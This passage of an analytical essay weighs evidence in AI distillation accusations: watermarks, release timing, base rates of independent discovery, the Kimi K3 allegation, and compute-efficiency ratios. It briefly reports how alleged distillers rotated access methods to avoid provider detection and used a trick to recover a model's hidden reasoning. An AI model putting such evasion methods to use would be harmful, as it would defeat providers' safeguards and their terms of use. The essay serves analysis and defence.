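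Anthropic's mark contains no information about the customer, so it could not show that a lab had used false accounts. A provider could solve much of this problem by using a separate key for accounts it suspects. Text marked with that key should rarely reach the public web, though some might, because a proxy service's other customers can post what they receive.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. The changes are meant to make the answers less useful for training, but a provider could also plant a mark by using a secret key to choose them. Xu and colleagues adapted their method from one designed to make student models perform worse. The agencies also say that the Chinese labs run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so heavy changes might alert them. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse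 answers without knowing why.

A match would persuade outsiders only if they knew the accuser had chosen the key before the suspect model came out. Otherwise, the accuser could have tried thousands of keys until one gave a low p-value by chance. A search of that size would not produce a z of 12, but it could easily produce a signal as weak as the one student models usually inherit. To prove when it chose the key, the lab would have to deposit it with an independent party before the suspect model's release. That party could run the test and report the result without publishing the key, which distillers could use to strip the mark.

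## How fast is too fast to be independent?

Most disputed models carry no planted mark, so accusers often point to timing. When a competitor matches a lab's advance within a few months, observers conclude that it could not have done so alone. Sometimes they are right. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, although the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most probable date. The bomb was a copy of the American plutonium design, which spies had passed to Moscow. But the CIA had also underestimated Soviet physicists. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. By his estimate, espionage explains only part of the CIA's four-year error.

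### What the argument needs

The argument depends on when the competitor started, how long honest work would have taken, and whether the method was really secret.

Accusers usually count from the leader's announcement, but the competitor may have been working on the same problem for years. Accusers also often estimate how long independent development should take from the leader's history, which includes dead ends that a follower can skip. A method is no longer fully secret once its owner has described the main idea in a blog post.

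Accusers also tend to single out the fastest follower. Lambert, in *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of the company Prime Intellect, counted seven or eight Chinese labs that build large models. If each of eight labs had a 10% chance of matching an advance honestly within four months, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%

It would be surprising if a lab named in advance got a fast result, but not if at least one of the eight labs did.

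### How often two teams find the same thing

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, such as calculus and natural selection. Robert Merton's *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) reported 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two people or teams, 51 involved three, and 34 involved four or more. In about a fifth of the cases, the discoveries were made within a single year, and in about a third they were spread over a decade or longer.

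These lists do not give a base rate, because they leave out the discoveries that only one person made. Derek de Solla Price estimated the missing number in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He assumed that scientists come upon the available discoveries at random, with an average of one discoverer each. The share of discoveries with k discoverers is then

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

The model predicts that 37% of potential discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, 18% have two and 6% have three. Of the discoveries that somebody makes, 42% therefore have more than one discoverer. The model also predicts one triple for every three doubles, close to the one for every three and a half in Merton's figures.

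If a fifth of those repeated discoveries fall within a year, about 8% of all discoveries have an independent twin that soon. This estimate is crude and comes from periods when news travelled slowly and few people worked on each problem. Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* (2020) finds modern cases by looking for papers that later scientists habitually cite together. Like the older lists, it does not measure how often a discovery has no twin. Nobody has published a rate for AI, but it is probably much higher than 8%, since the labs read the same papers and compete on the same tests.

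In February 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot published very similar ideas two days apart. An ordinary language model compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. To reduce that number, DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention*, dated February 16, and Moonshot's *MoBA*, dated February 18, both divide the earlier text into blocks and select the most relevant ones for detailed comparison. The designs differ in detail, as DeepSeek's also compares each token with a compressed summary of the whole text and with each of the most recent tokens.

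DeepSeek and Moonshot published their papers two days apart, which is too short a time for either lab to have copied the other's. Moonshot wrote that its method was already handling long requests to Kimi, and Enzhe Lu, one of the method's developers, wrote that work on it had begun in 2023 and gone through several failed versions. If Moonshot had published nothing and released a model using the method two months later, it would have looked like a quick copy of DeepSeek's.

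### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek opened a preview of its own reasoning model to the public on November 20, 69 days later, and Alibaba followed with QwQ-32B-Preview about a week after that. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot presented Kimi k1.5.

DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, in a paper on mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so counting from September 12 makes its work look faster than it was. OpenAI's announcement also disclosed the main idea, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a chain of thought, and reported that the results improved with more training and more time to think. It included a few complete examples of the reasoning, which OpenAI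 otherwise hid from users.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 also described two approaches that failed. One rewarded each step of the reasoning separately, and the other searched through many possible continuations, as a chess program does. Moonshot also reported doing without these techniques. Once DeepSeek had published its method, others could repeat it on a small scale almost immediately. On January 24, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported reproducing the central effect on a number puzzle for less than $30.

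The method was therefore simple enough to find and already half public, so the interval is almost no evidence that DeepSeek stole it. Three Chinese labs found it within about four months, which a shared hint explains at least as well as three separate thefts would. The interval does not show whether DeepSeek also trained on some of o1's text, though the tests on R1's answers gave some support for that.

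### Why followers are faster

A lab with ten candidate methods, exactly one of which works, and enough computing power to test one a month will need 5.5 months on average to find the right one. But the lab does not know that any of the ten works until somebody succeeds, and it may give up after three failures or never start. A competitor's announcement removes that doubt. A hint that reduces the ten candidates to three brings the average down to two months, and a complete recipe brings it down to one.

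A competitor can get the information lawfully or unlawfully. In July 2024, two months before o1-preview, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry, which any competitor could read. An engineer who changes jobs may remember which methods failed, and American trade-secret law can protect that knowledge. A stolen copy of the recipe would save about as much time as hiring a former employee who remembered it. An observer who knows only the dates cannot tell these cases apart.

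Followers have other advantages that involve no secrets. Lambert recounted asking a Kimi engineer why the Chinese labs' costs were low, and the engineer said it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. Brand described research teams of two or three hundred people who concentrate on a single model and have few customers to serve. He also thought that Chinese labs had started to buy more training data from outside companies. They may get the same data as American labs, but later and at a lower price. These advantages shorten the time a lab needs to develop a capability independently, which an accuser has to estimate.

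### The accusation against Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it had 2.8 trillion parameters and that developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for front-end coding (programming what users see on a screen). According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

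Six days later, on July 22, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model". He said Moonshot had built an internal platform that let it switch quickly between access methods to avoid detection, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He published no account records, dates or test results. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, thanked him and called illicit distillation industrial espionage, but the statements SiliconANGLE quotes from her add no evidence about K3. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said the same day that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

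The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce then also rejected them, arguing that distillation is common in both countries, in a statement CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Moonshot had not commented on Kratsios's allegation by July 23. *Moonshot AI Denies Distillation Rumors for 2.8-Trillion-Parameter Kimi K3 Model*, published by the anonymous website 0dev, reports that the company responded to rumours by saying K3 rests on an original architecture and not on distillation. Even if the report is accurate, this is a weak defence, because a lab can train an original architecture on answers from someone else's model.

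The architecture seems to be Moonshot's own work. Moonshot published Kimi Delta Attention, one of K3's two main changes, in the paper *Kimi Linear* in October 2025, and the other had also appeared before K3's release, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) had described a large system for generating practice tasks for agents and MuonClip, Moonshot's method for keeping the training of very large models stable. These publications show that the company could do original research well before Fable existed. They do not show what data it used for K3, which Moonshot did not disclose at launch.

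Two American researchers doubted the allegation because of the short time between the two models' releases. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch that Fable had been public only since July 1 and that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Nathan Lambert wrote that on this timeline Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for K3. He described fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process in which the lab generates and filters more data and then does extensive reinforcement learning. He added that the strongest models are often not the best teachers and that smaller ones sometimes work better, which makes it less likely that Moonshot would have rushed to switch to Fable. He also argued that if distillation were enough, any lab could now catch up with K3 by training on K3's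 answers.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it clear that distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", explained part of K3's performance, but nothing close to all of it. The observations he collected fit Claude in general. For instance, both K3 and Claude rate an AI bubble less likely to burst when the question involves investing in Anthropic. Gavin Leech, whom Zvi quotes, guessed that distillation from Claude accounted for 15% of K3's unusually large benchmark gains. He attributed only 3 of those 15 points to imitating Claude's outputs, and the rest to using strong models to grade or select data. These are one person's guesses, but they show how someone can believe the distillation happened and still think it contributed little.

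### Was K3 surprisingly fast?

Moonshot said at the launch that K3's overall performance trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Zvi put it about six months behind the best American models. The idea that Moonshot had matched Fable within weeks came largely from a few tests on which K3 did especially well, such as front-end coding. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, a preliminary calculation placed K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, so its timing needs no special explanation.

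The trend line may already include gains from distillation, though. The American agencies say that Chinese labs have been distilling American models since at least late 2024. If that is true, a model could be exactly on the trend line even if it had a good deal of help from Claude.

K3's uneven abilities are also ambiguous evidence. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the quality of its pre-training was about eight months behind, while Zvi thought its post-training was closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. Moonshot could have produced this gap by copying another model's post-training, which is easier to copy than pre-training, or simply by being good at reinforcement learning. British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker than the leading models at hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggested that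 this and its weaker mathematics could be signs of distillation. Fable's safeguards block many hacking requests, so a model distilled from it might have learned little about hacking, but this would not explain the weaker mathematics. A user quoted by Zvi had also seen weak hacking skills in all open-weight models, including those that came before Fable.

### Counting the days

Hancock counted from too late a date. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company first released the model on June 9. On June 12 the US government put it under export controls, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Access returned on July 1. K3 came out 37 days after Fable's first release, and Fable was available for about 18 of those days.

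Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, or roughly 250,000 a day. The table uses this figure to estimate how much Moonshot could have collected. It assumes, in the accusers' favor, that Moonshot sent all of these exchanges to Fable whenever it could.

| Period | Length | Most that Moonshot could have collected | What it could have done with the data |
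|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | 3 days | About 750,000 exchanges | Collection only |
| June 12 to July 1 | 19 days | None | Filter the data, fine-tune, start reinforcement learning |
| July 1 to 16 | 15 days | About 3.75 million | Late fine-tuning, grading of answers |
| July 16 to 27 | 11 days | About 2.75 million | Small changes before publishing the weights |

The first three days matter most. 750,000 exchanges would be a useful amount compared with Lambert's million prompts for fine-tuning, though they might contain far fewer complete tasks. MiniMax had shown that a lab with accounts already in place can move half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Moonshot would then have had 34 days to train on the data, which is tight but not impossible for a model of this size. The last row is there because the public has the weights that Moonshot promised by July 27, and the company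 may have kept adjusting the model after the launch.

None of these periods is long enough for pre-training, which takes months at this scale. K3's training data reportedly ends in early 2026, so Moonshot had probably collected its text before Fable existed. The company is also unlikely to have had earlier access to the same underlying model. Fable 5 shares that model with Mythos 5, which only selected partners received, and Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Fable could therefore have influenced the last weeks of K3's post-training but could not have supplied most of its ability. Kratsios's statement would be true even if Moonshot had used only a few thousand of Fable's answers.

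Older Claude models could have served as teachers for much longer. Anthropic had already reported Moonshot's campaign of over 3.4 million exchanges in February, and K2.5 was calling itself Claude in January. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out more than nine months before K3, among Moonshot's alleged teachers.

Anthropic's own report also points to the older models. It says that Moonshot saved Claude's replies, including those it had passed off as Kimi's, and used a trick to recover the hidden reasoning behind them. The report introduces the campaigns as aimed at Anthropic's Opus-class models, which also received most of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed. It says that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The only lab it describes trying to distil Fable is Zhipu (Z.AI), which gave up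 on extracting hacking skills because of the safeguards.

This is hard to reconcile with the agencies' claim that Moonshot took "significant" Fable data for K3. The agencies may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked, or seen traffic that reached Claude through cloud platforms. They may also have mistakenly named the newest Claude model when describing a campaign against older ones, much as they gave the wrong dates for DeepSeek's campaign. Based on the public evidence, Moonshot likely trained on Claude's outputs, but it is much less certain that these included Fable's.

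### When a short interval points away from copying

A distiller has to wait for the teacher's release, collect answers, train on them and test the result, so copying takes a minimum amount of time. An independent lab's release date does not depend on the teacher's, so the lab can release its model as soon as the day after the teacher comes out.

If an independent K3 was equally likely to appear on any day in the half-year after June 9, it had about a 20% chance of appearing within 37 days. If a lab that depended heavily on Fable had only a 10% chance of finishing that quickly, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. The short interval then counts against the accusation of copying, lowering its probability from one in two to one in three. If K3 had instead appeared two to four months after Fable, and the chance of a release in that period was 60% for a lab that distilled Fable and 33% for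 an independent one, the ratio would be 1.8 and the date would slightly favour copying.

These percentages are assumptions, and they apply only to heavy dependence on Fable. A lab that added a few of Fable's answers in the final week could have released K3 at almost any time, so the release date is not evidence for or against such limited use. A ratio of 0.5 for Fable also does not clear Moonshot of distilling Opus.

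A short interval does not rule out the theft of files, because a thief can start using a stolen recipe immediately and can release a renamed model from stolen weights in days. Such an interval is suspicious if independent development would have taken longer and the competitor had not already started.

### What a lab's records could settle

Dates are much stronger evidence when the competitor has reproduced something arbitrary. Many teams will discover that reinforcement learning improves reasoning, but few will independently mix eleven kinds of training data in the same unpublished proportions, or multiply a number by 0.0173 at a step where anything from 0.01 to 0.03 works equally well. If the first version of a competitor's code contains 0.0173 and its records show no earlier attempts with other values, the most likely explanation is that somebody gave them the number.

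Independent research usually leaves a trail of failures, like the two approaches DeepSeek abandoned or the early versions of Moonshot's attention method. A lack of failures is suspicious only if the method was hard to find, since a lab that starts from a published recipe may succeed on the first attempt. The trail is also useful as evidence only if it is hard to forge. A programmer can change the dates in a code repository, and someone who already knows the answer can run a few bad experiments to create a history. Cloud bills and a computing cluster's automatic logs are harder to fake, especially if an outside company holds them.

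For K3, the most useful record would be a copy of the weights saved before June 9. An independent evaluator could run the same tests on that copy and on the released model. If the earlier copy already scored nearly as well, Fable could have added very little, however much data Moonshot collected from it. If most of the improvement came in the last five weeks, Moonshot would have to show which data and reinforcement learning runs produced it.

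## Does strong performance on little computing power point to theft?

Accusers also point to computing power. American export controls bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, so when a Chinese model comes close to the best American ones, observers suspect hidden help. Days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a model, counted in operations such as multiplications. If SemiAnalysis was right about the shortage, K3 seems better than Moonshot's chips should allow.

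Inferring theft from strong performance on little compute requires estimating how much compute the capability needed and how much the rival used. For most disputed models, both estimates are so rough that the comparison could come out the same for an honest lab and a copier.

### Expected compute divided by actual compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a follower should need less than the leader did. If the leader used C₀ operations, the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, and the rival arrives t years later having used C operations, then

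ratio = C₀ / (gᵗ × C)

Suppose a lab first reached some capability with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the number required falls threefold each year. Nine months later, reaching the same capability should take 5 × 10²⁵ / 3^0.75, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If a rival did it with 10²⁵, the ratio of expected to actual operations is 2.2. A ratio near 1 needs no explanation, while a large one suggests that the known facts don't fully explain the result.

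### How quickly the requirement falls

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated training efficiency improves roughly 2 to 6 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other figures within that range. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months (2.8 times a year), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the improvement was 4 times a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated 3 times. The last figure is for the compute needed to run a model rather than train one, because it is based on the falling price of using open-weight models.

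Studies that compare the compute used by an earlier model and by later models that matched it find much faster yearly reductions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, but had little data and called the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* combined Epoch's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. For each level of the index, it tracked the models that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell about 60-fold a year, or by half about every two months.

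The choice of rate decides whether the rival in the example looks suspicious.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Expected compute after nine months | Ratio for a rival that used 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 8.9 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 |
| 60-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.2 |

At 60-fold the rival was wasteful, since it used more than four times what it needed.

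The high rates better fit a lab that is catching up, because it can use everything others have published since the leader's release, and because the tests that make up an index reward post-training as well as pre-training. But the high rates are also the least reliable. MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels, and if the first model to reach a level used more computing power than it needed, the next one makes progress look faster than it was. The record holders may also include models distilled from a competitor's. In that case the trend already includes some copying, and a ratio based on it can only reveal a lab that copied more than usual.

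Progress also comes in jumps, so a yearly average is a poor guide to any given nine months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Some methods help far more at large scale than at small. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a method doubles efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ operations but improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A lab that found such a method independently would look suspiciously efficient. But a lab that could run only small experiments might never see how useful the method was, so a leaked note about it would be especially valuable.

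### Estimating what the rival used

Outsiders usually estimate pre-training compute with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Only active weights count, so a mixture-of-experts model needs far less compute than its full size suggests. *Kimi K2* reports 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

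*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, estimates the cost of a training run by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent. It assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and rent for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Applied to K2, this method gives a cost of $3.6 million to $17 million. The $4.6 million that media reported for K2 Thinking, a later version, falls within that range. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the figure was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

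The rule covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of compute, which outsiders can seldom estimate because labs rarely publish how much they used. Leaving out reinforcement learning, or the experiments that came before the final run, makes a rival look more efficient than it was. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. The Z.ai and MiniMax figures come from documents the companies filed before selling shares in Hong Kong, and cover roughly the year before those filings.

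### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known case of a model that seemed too cheap is DeepSeek-V3. In December 2024, DeepSeek's technical report put its training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek wrote that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many commentators still compared it with the entire budgets of American labs. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs.

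The figure is believable as the price of a single run. V3 has 37 billion active weights and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips could have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2.8 million chip-hours at full speed in the low-precision format that DeepSeek used. DeepSeek therefore needed to reach about 22% of peak speed, well inside the range that Denain and Wu consider normal.

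The omitted research probably used several times as much compute as the final run. If V3's final run took the same share of DeepSeek's research compute as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, that compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million in total, excluding salaries. That is still low by American standards, but not implausibly low.

The NSA, CISA and FBI raised a different objection in their September advisory. They called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it "does not include the true cost of the data" that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. The agencies cite billions of tokens in all. At $15 per million, the price Moonshot now charges for K3's answers, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3% of the published figure. The agencies probably meant what American companies spent building the models that generated those tokens. That would be a huge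 sum, but no lab counts other people's research in its own training costs, and by the same standard the American labs would have to include the cost of the human writing they trained on. The objection also fits later versions of V3 better than the one that cost $5.6 million, because most of the teacher models the advisory lists came out after that version.

Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, did a version of the ratio calculation in January 2025. He assumed that costs fall fourfold each year and allowed for V3 being somewhat worse than the best American models. He wrote that a cost about eight times lower than that of American models from a year earlier would be on trend, so he thought V3's cost needed no special explanation. Gregory Allen, in testimony to the House science committee, traced some of DeepSeek's savings to its parent company High-Flyer, an investment firm that uses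 machine learning and had long worked to get more out of its chips. He rejected the conclusion that leading AI no longer needs large numbers of advanced chips.

### How good is the model really?

The expected compute depends on which earlier model the rival has matched, and small differences of opinion on this matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If the requirement for any fixed capability also falls threefold a year, then ranking a rival level with an American model released three months later roughly doubles the ratio:

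(5 × 3)^0.25 ≈ 2

Analysts disagree about how far Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that K3 had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months.

The answer also depends on the test. K3 came first in front-end coding, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did far worse in hacking tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, though it beat Z.AI's GLM-5.2. On CritPt, a set of research-level science problems, K3 scored 23.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%, according to *Kimi K3*, ArXivIQ's summary of Moonshot's technical report. An accuser will therefore calculate a much higher ratio of performance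 to computing power from front-end coding than from hacking. In a general evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in both performance and cost, but no comparable evaluation of K3 has appeared.

A developer can also raise a model's scores without much training compute. Training on practice problems similar to those on a popular test raises the score faster than the model's general ability. A reasoning model can also score higher by writing more before it answers, which shifts computing from training to use. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), states that the company ran all its tests at maximum effort. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese financial exams, found that more effort raised both the score and the cost for every model with an effort setting. On the same benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with further post-training and no increase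 in size, beat K3 by 3.5 points.

### What each explanation predicts

If the ratio is still large after all this, theft is only one of several explanations. They differ in where the saving should appear.

| Explanation | Pre-training | Post-training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods | Less compute than expected, and others who repeat the methods also save | May need less | Often cheaper, because the model does less work per token |
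| Undeclared or rented chips | A normal amount, more than the declared chips could supply | A normal amount | No saving |
| Distillation | Little saving | Less than expected, mostly at the start | No saving |
| Stolen secrets | Less than expected, and published methods do not account for it | May need less | Cheaper only if the secret concerns the model's design |
| Stolen weights | Almost none | Only what the thief adds | Same as for the original model on the same chips |

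Distillation saves compute mainly because the teacher generates the data on its owner's machines, which frees the distilling lab's chips for other work, as CNAS points out. But the lab still has to pre-train its own model. If pre-training normally takes half of all the compute, a lab that got the whole benefit of post-training without using any compute on it would still need half the usual total, a ratio of only 2. A teacher that helped clean the pre-training data might raise this ratio, but nobody has measured by how much.

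The best way to look for distillation is therefore to compare the raw pre-trained model with the finished assistant. If the raw model is about as good as its compute predicts and the assistant is far better, the unexplained gain came from post-training. Skilled reinforcement learning could also explain that gain, as it could for K3.

Stolen secrets would reduce how much failed research a lab has to do, so its final training runs should make up a larger share of its research compute. Denain and Wu looked for this effect among followers, which can learn what works from publications, rumours and distillation as well as from theft. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax also makes video models, and one, Hailuo 02, accounted for about 40% of its estimated training compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.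 Denain and Wu consider three companies too few for a conclusion.

### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, according to its description on Hugging Face (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*). The launch announcement didn't give the number of training tokens or the amount of compute. If Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did for K2, pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations. If it used 50 trillion, pre-training took about 3 × 10²⁵.

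Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI knows how much compute the comparable American models needed either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, so 10²⁶ is a reasonable guess for the leader. Suppose also that K3 matched a model from six months earlier, a gap between Lambert's estimate and Epoch's average.

| Yearly fall in the requirement | Expected compute | Ratio if K3 used 10²⁵ | Ratio if K3 used 3 × 10²⁵ |
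|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.1 | 2.4 |
| 3-fold | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 | 1.9 |
| 6-fold | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 | 0.4 |

K3 used either about a seventh of the compute expected for its performance or more than twice the expected amount, depending on assumptions that nobody outside the companies can check. If the leader used half or twice as much compute as guessed here, every ratio in the table also halves or doubles.

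Moonshot says that K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2. Epoch AI calls the product of compute and such a gain "effective compute". K3 had 8 to 26 times as much effective compute as K2, and most of the increase could have come from using more chips for longer. K2 came out a year before K3, so a 2.5-fold gain is near the low end of the 2-to-6 yearly range and would need no outside help. Moonshot measured the figure itself, but others can check part of it. In Moonshot's published experiments, a model with Attention Residuals, one of K3's new components, matched an ordinary one with 20% less compute, which is a 1.25-fold gain. Moonshot credits the rest to its other new attention method, a design that activates a smaller share of the weights, and better "training and data recipes". The recipes are the hardest part to check. They could include data filtered by a stronger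 model, although Moonshot hasn't said so.

Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's business side, denied that the company had built K3 by distillation and instead credited three innovations, according to Asia Times. One was MuonClip, which he said doubles training efficiency. But Moonshot had already used MuonClip for K2, so it cannot explain why K3 is more efficient than K2. It might explain part of Moonshot's advantage over labs that use older methods.

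The White House's accusation in July was about chips as well as distillation. Michael Kratsios wrote in the same post that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which export controls keep out of China. Kratsios did not say how many chips there were or when Moonshot had used them. According to The Next Web's summary of a Bloomberg report, a person familiar with the company confirmed that it had a channel for Blackwell chips through Southeast Asia, but did not say whether Moonshot bought or rented them. Buying them breaks American rules, while renting them abroad is apparently allowed until the proposed Remote Access Security Act takes effect, according to Tom's Hardware. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*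 reports that the Commerce Department is formally investigating whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot have access to advanced American chips.

Moonshot may not have needed the Thai Blackwell chips to pre-train K3. Bloomberg also reported that it trained the model on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips supplied by Alibaba, one of its main investors. Sources said the chips were H200s, which Alibaba denied, though it did not deny supplying the cluster. If they were H200s running at 25% of peak speed, 90 days would yield about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the higher estimate for K3. The remaining capacity would have had to cover experiments and reinforcement learning, and Moonshot may have wanted the Thai chips for those, or to serve customers. It was short of chips after the launch, when it stopped taking new subscribers and started a waiting list.

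Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distillation and of secretly having plenty of advanced chips. Both accusations may be true, but they weaken each other as explanations for K3's quality. The more chips Moonshot had, the less surprising that quality is, and the less distillation is needed to explain it. If the Thai chips had raised K3's compute from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵, its performance per unit of compute would have been two thirds lower. Someone who makes the accusation about chips therefore cannot also argue that K3 was too good for the chips Moonshot had.

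Public counts of a Chinese lab's chips are probably too low in general. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, traced restricted Nvidia chips that still reach China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. Counts of Nvidia chips also miss Chinese hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its 1.6-trillion-weight model LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese-made chips, according to Fortune (2026). Scarcity can also push a lab towards legitimate research on efficiency. Fortune reported that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," and said this had pushed the company towards such research.

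### How large a gap would mean something

The errors in the inputs multiply, so a ratio has to be large before it stands out. Suppose that the leader's compute, the rival's compute and the rival's position on the capability scale could each easily be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the fall in the requirement by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the combined typical error is

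exp(√(3 × (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²)) ≈ 3.5

If these are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale, an honest lab of average efficiency would show a ratio above 3.5 about one time in six, and above 12 or 13 about one time in 44.

A lab that used distillation to avoid spending any compute on post-training would have a true ratio of 2, and its measured ratio would be above 3.5 about one time in three. A measured ratio above 3.5 therefore gives a likelihood ratio for distillation of only about 2, even on this assumption, which favours the accuser. A measured ratio above 12 or 13 raises the likelihood ratio to about 3. A lab that had concealed two thirds of its compute would produce either result more often than the distilling lab, so undeclared chips would be the better guess.

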